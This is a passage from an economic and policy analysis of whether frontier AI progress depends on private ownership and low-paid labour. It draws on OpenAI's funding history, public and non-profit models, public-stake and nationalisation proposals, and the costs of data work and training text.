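TSMC, which now makes almost every leading AI chip, began as a government project. In 1976 Taiwan's public Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, a former senior executive at Texas Instruments, to run the institute, and soon asked him to start a chip company.

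Chang proposed a factory that would make only chips designed by other companies. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. When TSMC opened in 1987, a government fund owned nearly half of it, and the Dutch electronics company Philips owned just over a quarter. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to supply most of the rest. The new company took over a plant and staff from the public institute.

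TSMC is the clearest case against the view that only private owners in this industry will take a large risk on an unproven idea, because the state invested when experienced private companies wouldn't. But unlike a Soviet ministry, TSMC had to win orders from foreign customers who could go elsewhere, and the government left Chang to run it and later sold most of its shares. Its success therefore supports public investment combined with competition, but is weak evidence about how a public monopoly would have done.

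China's recent record also shows that public bodies differ widely. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese patents in technologies the US Defense Department considers critical. As the number of patents rose, their quality did not decline relative to American ones. Universities, most of which are public in China, played a much greater role than state-owned companies or government facilities. A forecast that treats "the state" as one kind of owner would miss this difference.

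### Technologies that stalled

Some technologies stopped advancing, or went backwards, although engineers knew how to continue.

| Technology | How far it got | What ended or slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed flight to the Moon | Twelve Americans walked there between 1969 and 1972 | The US government cut the budget after winning the race with the Soviet Union |
| American supersonic airliner | Boeing was building prototypes in 1971 | Congress stopped the money after objections to cost, noise and pollution |
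| Concorde | British and French airlines flew it from 1976 to 2003 | High running costs, a fatal crash in 2000 and weak demand |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Four plants | Voters turned against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Over a fifth of electricity in 2010 | The government closed the plants after the Fukushima accident, the last in 2023 |
| New nuclear plants in the US | More than 100 reactors | Rising building costs and slower growth in demand, then the Three Mile Island accident |

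The type of owner doesn't distinguish these technologies from ones that kept advancing. Governments paid for Apollo and Concorde, and private utilities ordered most American reactors. In each case, someone who could stop the spending decided the technology was no longer worth its cost or danger.

The Apollo programme shows that a government can spend heavily on a technology and then abruptly cut back. It cost about $25 billion at the time, or around $300 billion in today's money, which is roughly a tenth of what Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend on data centres between 2025 and 2028. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966 and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 1975. Factories stopped making the Saturn V rocket, and nobody walked on the Moon in the half-century after the programme ended.

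Anyone who had extended the trend in spaceflight from 1957 to 1969 would have predicted bases on Mars by the 1980s. The forecast would have failed because it assumed a level of spending that depended on one government's wish to beat another. Trend lines for frontier AI have the same weakness. But unlike Apollo, which had one sponsor and no customers, frontier AI has several sponsors in more than one country and customers who already pay its developers tens of billions of dollars a year.

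Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, as its designers had promised, but few people would pay enough for the time it saved. AI models could likewise keep improving on tests after most users had stopped caring about the difference, and developers would then struggle to fund new ones.

AI progress has also stalled when sponsors withdrew. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's science funding council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and the council cut its funding for AI research. DARPA reduced its funding of open-ended AI research at about the same time. Another slump followed when the market for rule-based AI collapsed in 1987. Computers kept getting faster and a few researchers kept working through both slumps, so the field could recover when money returned. These "AI winters" are a closer parallel to a possible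 crash today than Apollo is, although AI in the 1970s had almost no commercial income to lose.

If AI lost its funding, more would also remain usable than after Apollo ended. Nobody could return to the Moon without new rockets, but people could keep copying and running trained models as long as they had working chips. Progress at the frontier could slow sharply while existing models continued to spread.

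Public opposition would have to be unusually widespread to have the same effect as a loss of funding. Italian voters closed their country's reactors, but France, where a state-owned company ran the nuclear plants, kept its own and sold electricity to Italy. Similarly, a country that banned the training of large models could still use foreign ones unless it banned those too.

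## AI projects under public, non-profit and shared ownership

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, became a company that capped investors' returns in 2019, and became a more ordinary corporation in 2025. Because it pursued the same goal throughout, its history is better evidence than most of how a change of ownership affects an AI developer.

### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI's founders planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, one of the founders, urged the others to announce $1 billion and offered to cover any shortfall. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a March post that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk puts his donations at about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

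Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in December show why this stopped being enough. Ilya Sutskever, then its research chief, wrote in mid-2017 that until recently nobody could make many chips work together on a single experiment. Google could run more experiments than a university, but not much bigger ones, so universities kept up. He wrote that researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips, and a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI was founded to build.

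That July, Greg Brockman, another founder, listed the stages he expected: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks for the date. Six months later he reported that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". An investor who thinks a project has a one-in-fifty chance of returning 100 times the money can expect, on average, to double it, while a donor gets nothing back. Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay.

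In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A few months later, Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that even this was very little compared with what OpenAI would need. Microsoft's investment eventually reached $13 billion.

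OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before the new company existed, so the non-profit had already found the approach that mattered and begun to scale it up. It lacked the money for the later steps. Outside estimates put GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million, which donors could have paid, but GPT-4's cost more than $100 million, nearly as much as the non-profit had raised in total.

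OpenAI last changed its structure in October 2025, when it removed the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. The restructuring also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, according to Fortune (2025).

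The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors, so a charity formally controls one of the leading AI developers. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. When an earlier non-profit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days on condition that the old board left. OpenAI's later record is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would perform under a charity that could overrule its investors and staff.

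### What the Musk trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. At the trial in spring 2026, Altman testified that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. He said he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman replied that he didn't believe he could raise $200 billion for a non-profit through philanthropy.

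Molo's comparison is fairly good for 2019 but poor for 2026. Three billion dollars is three times Microsoft's first investment. But Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*, and at that rate $3 billion would cover about three weeks. Stanford can also ask generations of wealthy graduates for donations. Altman's $200 billion doesn't quite answer Molo's point, because it is roughly the current value of the Foundation's shares, with the company valued at $852 billion, and OpenAI never had to raise that sum in donations.

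Both sides had something to gain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that Brockman's stake is worth close to $30 billion, though he never invested any money. In September 2017, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk that the idea of a financial return within two or three years was driving their decisions. Musk had wanted to run the for-profit himself. In 2018 he also told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", which supports Altman's account of the cost, whatever Altman's motives.

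On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Because the court never decided whether OpenAI had needed to seek profit, the useful evidence from the case is in the emails and testimony.

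That evidence shows donations ran out. A critic can reply that taxes might have funded OpenAI instead. In that case, OpenAI's history shows a shortage of public money, not a need for private profit. Sam Altman may have sought public money. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that he asked American officials for billions in 2017, saying China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and an official called the claim a sales pitch.

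The reply is right up to a point, because a government could have bought everything that Microsoft's money bought. But in 2019 OpenAI needed to convince only one company, and it did. Like the argument from accumulation, OpenAI's history does more to explain why private owners moved first than to show that nobody else could pay now.

### Models from public and non-profit developers

Several projects have trained large models without a profit-seeking owner, or without a data centre of their own. The scores below are for MMLU, an older and easier version of the MMLU-Pro exam. Guessing earns 25 per cent on MMLU. The tests used slightly different settings, so a gap of a few points means little. Compute is given in total operations.

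| Model | Owner | Main funding | Compute | Score | Frontier model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | BigScience, a volunteer research project | French public computing grant worth about €3 million | 4 × 10²³ | 39% | Google's PaLM: 2.5 × 10²⁴, 69% |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 70% | OpenAI's GPT-4: 2.1 × 10²⁵, 86% |
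| INTELLECT-1, November 2024 | Prime Intellect, a start-up | Venture capital and contributed computing | 6 × 10²² | 50% | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵, 87% |
| OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit | The fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, plus partners | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 77% | OpenAI's GPT-4.5: probably over 10²⁶, 91% |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Swiss federal money | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About 70% | OpenAI's GPT-5: unpublished, about 92% |

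All five projects were behind the frontier model beside them, and where the figures are known, they also used less compute. The exam understates the more recent gaps because strong models score close together near the top. Finding out how much of the shortfall came from ownership requires comparing each project with a company that had a similar amount of compute.

More than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM on a state supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3, which scored 44 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, but it had to learn 46 human languages as well. DeepMind's Chinchilla used only about 1.5 times BLOOM's compute and scored 68 per cent. DeepMind had discovered that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. It published this finding on 29 March 2022, when BLOOM had been training for less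 than three weeks using the older approach. The volunteers had a fixed allocation of computer time, so they could hardly start again.

So BLOOM's budget explains less of its gap than the table suggests. A private laboratory had run hundreds of test models to find a better training recipe. The volunteers got the result slightly too late to use it, but the next public project could use it for free.

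Of these projects, Falcon comes closest to testing what a rich public owner can do. Abu Dhabi's government institute trained it with about 4.5 times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had come out two months earlier, but it scored only a point or two higher. Falcon was not very efficient, though it was near the front of the open-weight field. It was well behind GPT-4, which had more than five times Falcon's compute. Abu Dhabi could have afforded a larger run. Its state-backed investment company MGX has since put money into OpenAI and xAI, so some of the capital behind private American AI companies belongs to a foreign government.

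OLMo provides the best evidence that a non-profit can use compute well. The Allen Institute publishes the OLMo models' weights, training text, code and intermediate versions. OLMo 2 32B scored within about six points of an Alibaba model of the same size, with little more than a third of the compute. It still relied on private firms. Google provided the chips it trained on, and some of the examples used to refine it came from commercial models.

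The institute is limited by how much compute it can get. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. OpenAI's planned spending on computing for 2026 is more than 1,600 times that annual amount, a gap too large for any plausible difference in efficiency to make up.

Apertus differs in having an almost exact private match. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. It came out over a year earlier and scored around 84 per cent, against about 70 for Apertus. The cost of the main training run can't explain that difference.

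Some of the 14-point gap between the Swiss model and Meta's on MMLU comes from what a public owner wanted. The Swiss team covered more than 1,000 languages, gave about 40 per cent of the training text to languages other than English, and left out websites that had asked AI developers to stay away. MMLU is in English and measures none of this, though a user who needs Romansh would regard the choice of languages as progress. Meta had also trained several generations of models before this one and could spend far more on experiments and later training. Nobody has trained the Swiss model on Meta's text, so the available results don't show how much of the gap comes from the Swiss team's choices and how much from Meta's budget and experience.

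### Training on scattered computers

Prime Intellect wants many owners to train a model together without any of them needing a huge data centre. In ordinary training, chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. For INTELLECT-1, each site trained its own complete copy of the model and exchanged changes with the other sites only every 100 steps. The software also stored each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these two measures cut traffic between the sites by a factor of 400 (100 × 4), so an ordinary internet connection could carry it.

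INTELLECT-1 was trained across five countries on three continents, using up to 112 H100 chips at once in professional servers rather than home computers. It performed about as well as private models of its size from the year before, so sharing the work did not ruin the result. But its training used only about 1/600 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Each site also had to hold the whole model, which limits the model's size to what each site's machines can store.

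Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because most of the work is writing answers to problems, which each site can do separately. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) this way, starting from a finished Alibaba model, but improved on it only a little. Although the company was founded to avoid central clusters, it used 512 chips in a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3 (November 2025), which it built on a model by the Chinese company Zhipu.

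Projects with shared ownership of the machines have produced working models, but so far only with a private company organising the work, and at a scale far below the frontier. The economic obstacle seems more serious than the technical one. Someone who owns 10,000 good chips can rent them to OpenAI at a high price, so a volunteer project has to offer a better reason to contribute them.

### Who owns the Chinese developers

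China might seem to be the obvious test of state-led AI, but private owners control most of its leading developers.

- DeepSeek belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer paid for V3 and R1 without outside investors.
- Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a public company with shareholders around the world.
- Moonshot raised venture capital. Alibaba bought about 36 per cent of it for some $800 million in its 2024 financial year.
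- Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and took money from funds belonging to Beijing, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Zhuhai, as well as from private investors. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day before MiniMax did.

Of these four, Zhipu is where state money matters most. Elsewhere, state support is usually indirect. In early 2025 China set up a national fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI companies. Another state fund, with 344 billion yuan, invests in the chip industry, and cities offer AI firms cheap computing and office space. But in February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI within three years, more than six times the size of the AI fund.

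The state can gain considerable control over a company through a stake that provides almost no funding. For instance, a government-linked investor holds 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its directors. A company's list of shareholders therefore doesn't fully show who decides what it does.

China has also had true public laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit with government backing, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, although only some of them were active for any given word. Huawei trained PanGu-α, an early answer to GPT-3, on machines belonging to the state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory. So Chinese public bodies were willing to pay for very large models before ChatGPT made their value obvious. Tang Jie, the scientist who led Wu Dao, also co-founded the company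 Zhipu, and companies have produced China's strongest models since.

This could mean that public laboratories lose in the end, or that they did their job by training people and proving that large models were feasible. The Chinese record fits either interpretation. But it counts against the idea that only American venture capital can produce a near-frontier model, because a hedge fund, a retailer and several city governments have all helped to pay for one.

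### How large a project the US government could fund

The public and non-profit models above were all cheap by the standards of a national government. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked what the United States could train if it spent on AI at the rate it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion today. NASA cost 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion.

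Their calculation for three years of spending at the Apollo rate is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips doing 30 per cent more computation per dollar than the previous year's. An H100 does 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and 8.64 million is the number of seconds in 100 days of training. Chips in use reach about 0.4 of their theoretical speed, and the final 2 is included because using less precise numbers doubles the rate.

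Berg and Ho made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assuming that the government pooled nearly all the resulting chips. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, between the two estimates, is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model in July 2025, when they wrote. Companies growing at their usual pace would reach that scale about two years later.

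They think electricity would not stop it. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, but American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027 alone, and the government could use emergency powers to put its own orders first. Time is a harder constraint, because developers normally work up to a big training run through a series of smaller ones. Each experiment depends on the last, so money does little to shorten the series.

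The estimate concerns what is physically possible. Berg and Ho assume ample political support and say they aren't predicting or recommending such a project. A government that spent $244 billion a year, the Apollo rate, would also no longer be outspending the companies. Morgan Stanley's forecast for data centres averages about $725 billion a year worldwide, three times as much.

The country would still gain from pooling its AI chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting them under one organisation, with no extra money or power, would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five and bring the next stage forward by about a year. But one set of managers would then choose which methods the country tried. If the chips had been pooled in early 2022, those managers might well have used them all on BLOOM's methods.

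This strongly supports the investment claim. Given the money and the chips, a model trained with 10²⁹ operations doesn't need a private owner. But the government in this scenario buys from Nvidia, and so indirectly from TSMC and ASML, and it would hire people whom private companies had trained. The estimate therefore covers public ownership of one stage of an industry that otherwise stays private.

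### A public stake in the companies

Most of the political proposals of 2026 would keep the existing AI developers but change who owns their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest on 18 June. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies, those with more than $200 million in annual sales according to Fortune (2026). Google and other companies that also have non-AI businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the public could own half of them.

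A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote with them. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5 per cent annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

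Paying the tax in stock would change who owns the companies without taking cash out of them, so at first they would have the same chips and staff. It would affect progress later, through dividends and new investment.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies pay almost no dividends because they put their profits into growth, and that a 5 per cent dividend is about ten times the usual rate. If the other shareholders received the same dividend, the companies would pay out $700 billion a year, close to the average yearly spending on data centres that Morgan Stanley forecasts. Paying the public alone would cost half that. An owner who insisted on the dividend would be putting payments ahead of investment in chips. The fund could take less and let the companies grow, but this would delay the $1,000 payments.

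The tax could also deter new investors. Suppose an investor will put $100 into an AI company only if they expect it to grow to at least $120, and they currently expect $130. If they come to think there is a one-in-three chance that the government will again take half the shares, the expected return falls to about $108, and they will invest elsewhere. Calling the tax "one-time" prevents this only if investors believe it. A government could make up the shortfall by investing public money, but the bill is written only to collect money from AI.

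Other objections are about state power. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* says the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI sector and the wider economy. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies* notes that Norway's fund, which Senator Sanders cites as a model, may not own more than 10 per cent of a listed company. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with so much at stake would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The senator's office says the companies would bear any fall in value. That is true on paper, but once voters are used to an annual payment, a fall would also be a political problem for the government.

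That last objection has opposing implications for forecasts of AI progress. A government that can't let AI companies fail would probably keep funding them through a crash, which would make progress steadier. But it might also protect them from rivals, and by Arrow's reasoning a protected company has less reason to improve.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think such warnings are exaggerated. Public bodies own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies, including a 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel that is now worth five times what the government paid. These examples show that a firm can keep operating and raising money with the state as a shareholder. They are less useful for judging a 50 per cent stake held by a commission with a mandate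 to block decisions.

OpenAI has suggested a much smaller version, in which each large developer would give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware calculates that OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. A 5 per cent stake would hardly affect how fast any developer trained models. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had rejected the plan in private.

Both funds depend on AI continuing to improve. Sanders makes his bill's larger promises of health care, education and housing conditional on the companies growing as fast as many analysts expect. The first $1,000 also depends on AI improving, because a valuation of $7 trillion already reflects investors' hopes for future models. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the fund would shrink if the commission used that power.

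### Nationalising after a crash

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubt that the two companies can make a lasting profit. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the leading models are so alike that prices fall, and open-weight developers give away models that are nearly as good. If investors reach the same conclusion, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both companies as they fail.

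One proposal would split each AI company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, which Congress would oversee. The data centres would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges, as with water or electricity. The proposal's supporters point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and that the United States has long experience with public supercomputers.

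Their condition had not been met when they wrote in August 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of that year, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But growing revenue doesn't prove that a company will ever make a profit, so it is reasonable to ask in advance what should happen in a crash.

The plan's weakest point is pay. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service, and they accept that some researchers would leave. Google, Meta and xAI would gladly hire them. In 2018 OpenAI lost recruits almost entirely over money, which suggests that lower pay would hurt the project. But the government could pay more than the plan allows without creating a new kind of institution, because contractors run nearly all of America's national laboratories and their staff are not civil servants. Private offers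 would also be lower after a crash.

Paying for computing is a bigger obstacle to staying at the frontier. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress manages about $200 billion of research and development a year. OpenAI's planned computing bill for 2026 would take a quarter of that, and Anthropic's would take more. Schneier and Sanders would spend less by ending the race between rival training runs, limiting training to what its public benefits justified, and making AI useful rather than pursuing AGI.

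Some readers who replied on Schneier's blog did not trust the present administration, or any other, with the technology. A public laboratory that answers to Congress also answers to whoever controls Congress. The bill's commission has the same problem, and so would a Manhattan Project for AI, where one government would hold the most capable model and could keep it secret. Dividing ownership among states, universities and regional utilities would reduce the danger, but it would also give up the pooling of resources that makes a public project fast.

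Schneier and Sanders' proposal is the only one of these that would still make sense if AI stopped improving, since it aims to keep existing models running and useful. If a government carried it out, frontier progress in those two laboratories would probably slow sharply. The slowdown would result from the decision to buy less compute, so it would not be evidence of what a public laboratory could do with OpenAI's budget.

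## Whether progress needs unpaid data and low-paid labour

Giving half of OpenAI's shares to the public would not raise the pay of anyone who labels its data. The claim that AI progress depends on exploitation therefore has to be tested separately, by asking whether the models would have been too expensive or much worse if people had been offered fair terms or had been free to refuse.

### What data workers earn

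Critics attacked OpenAI because the Kenyan workers who filtered violent text for it earned less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024). *Time* found that OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, were worth about $200,000 and set a rate of $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover its other costs. Some workers said reading the material had left them mentally scarred.

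At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. Paying the workers an extra $20 an hour would have cost $320,000, or about 0.3 per cent of what GPT-4 cost to train. OpenAI's progress didn't depend on the low wage in this contract. But higher pay would not have made the material less disturbing, and some workers with better options might have refused the work at any wage OpenAI was likely to offer.

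Pay for AI training work now varies enormously. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and the industry average is $31, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Some workers describe getting as little as €3. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to train models, compiled the $31 average from job sites, so the figure may miss many of the worst-paid workers. Mercor says its own workers average $111. By October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

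Developers pay experts because simple examples are no longer enough to improve their models. A program can check whether a piece of code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. So developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, which training software can use to score a model's answers. Mercor's chief executive says developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, which gives those experts some bargaining power.

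Their conditions can still be bad. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. Another company's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's website. Some weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor and did. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. Dagens PS reports that another worker said they lost $3,000 in unpaid earnings when a company closed their account over alleged cheating.

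Giving workers more job security would also cost money, but not a prohibitive amount. Two weeks' notice pay on a three-month project would add about 15 per cent to its wage bill.

### How much of a model's cost is data work

The best published breakdown of development costs has no separate line for data work. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of chips, energy and research staff for several large models, including experiments as well as the final training run:

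| Item | Share of cost | Share if staff's company shares are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Anthropic's accounts are newer but no more detailed on this point. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, or 58 per cent of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Spending on data work must be part of the other 42 per cent, along with salaries, marketing and all other costs.

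Zhu and Kang give a much higher estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies and got about 3.1 times the compute cost of that year's leading models. But they counted only the compute for each model's final training run, and some of the labelling companies' revenue came from customers who don't build frontier models. OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had total revenue of about $870 million that year.

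Zhu and Kang are more convincing about small developers. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning, using about 140,000 examples. Paying people $100 for each example would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. MiniMax could have avoided much of this expense by distilling examples from another company's model. A rise in experts' pay would therefore affect a developer on a small budget far more than it would affect OpenAI.

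Mercor's finances allow a rough comparison between what frontier developers spend on contractors' work and what they spend on compute. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of it to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Model developers accounted for 91 per cent of that revenue, or about $560 million. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on compute for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training over the whole year, The Decoder reports.

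If the whole labelling industry sold five times as much to developers as Mercor did, its sales would be $2.8 billion in half a year, about 13 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on training and research. Google, Meta and xAI buy data too, and adding their compute would lower the percentage. The factor of five is a guess, but data work is probably under a tenth of the cost of developing frontier models. Mercor's growth suggests that developers are spending more on data, although an old OpenAI forecast, reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, had data purchases falling from $500 million a year to $200 million by the end of the decade.

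### If data workers' pay tripled

If annotation takes a share a of total cost and its price rises k-fold, then

rise in total cost = a × (k − 1).

A developer with a fixed budget would have to take the money from something else. Under the table's assumptions, the developer cuts all its other spending equally, including compute, and frontier compute normally grows fivefold a year. The delay is how long compute growth would take to make up for the cut.

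| Annotation's share of cost | Rise in total if pay triples | Cut in other spending on a fixed budget | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | About 5 days |
| 5% | 10% | 11% | About 25 days |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | About 5 months |

Even in the table's last row, progress is delayed but doesn't stop. The table also overstates the cost of fair pay, because it triples everyone's pay, including that of lawyers who earn $400 an hour. If annotation is 5 per cent of total cost and a fifth of that goes to badly paid people, tripling only their pay adds 2 per cent. The claim that progress needs exploitation is therefore weak for low-paid labour, unless exploitation is meant in Marx's sense, which covers any profit from hired work.

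### Paying people to write the text again

The same calculation doesn't work for text, because developers paid nothing for most of it and so there is no price to triple. Any estimate has to assume a price. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. With wage assumptions they call highly conservative, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

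The basic calculation is

cost = words ÷ words written per hour × hourly wage.

Apertus and Llama 3.1 each used 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, writing that much would take 11 billion hours, or more than five million people working full-time for a year. This would cost about $22 billion at $2 an hour and about $220 billion at $20 an hour. The cost is proportional to the wage, so tripling the assumed wage also triples the ratio of writing cost to training cost. The wage would have to be a tenth of the one assumed before any model in the study cost as much to train as its text would cost to write.

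The ratio of writing costs to training costs should fall as models get bigger. Training costs rise with the number of parameters and tokens, while writing costs rise only with the number of tokens. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, costs ten times as much to train, but the text costs no more to write. One collection of text can also be used to train many models, which spreads its cost further.

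A more basic objection is that nobody needs to write the text again. People wrote it mostly for other reasons, and many of them were paid by an employer or a publisher. The cost of hiring them now is a reasonable measure of how much labour the models draw on, but it poorly reflects what a writer would accept to let a developer use an old blog post, which for many people might be very little.

### What Anthropic paid for books

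The largest observed payment for training text comes from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic has stayed in business despite the settlement, which equals about 12 per cent of its operating expenses for 2025. OpenAI spent nearly four times the settlement amount on sales and marketing that year, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

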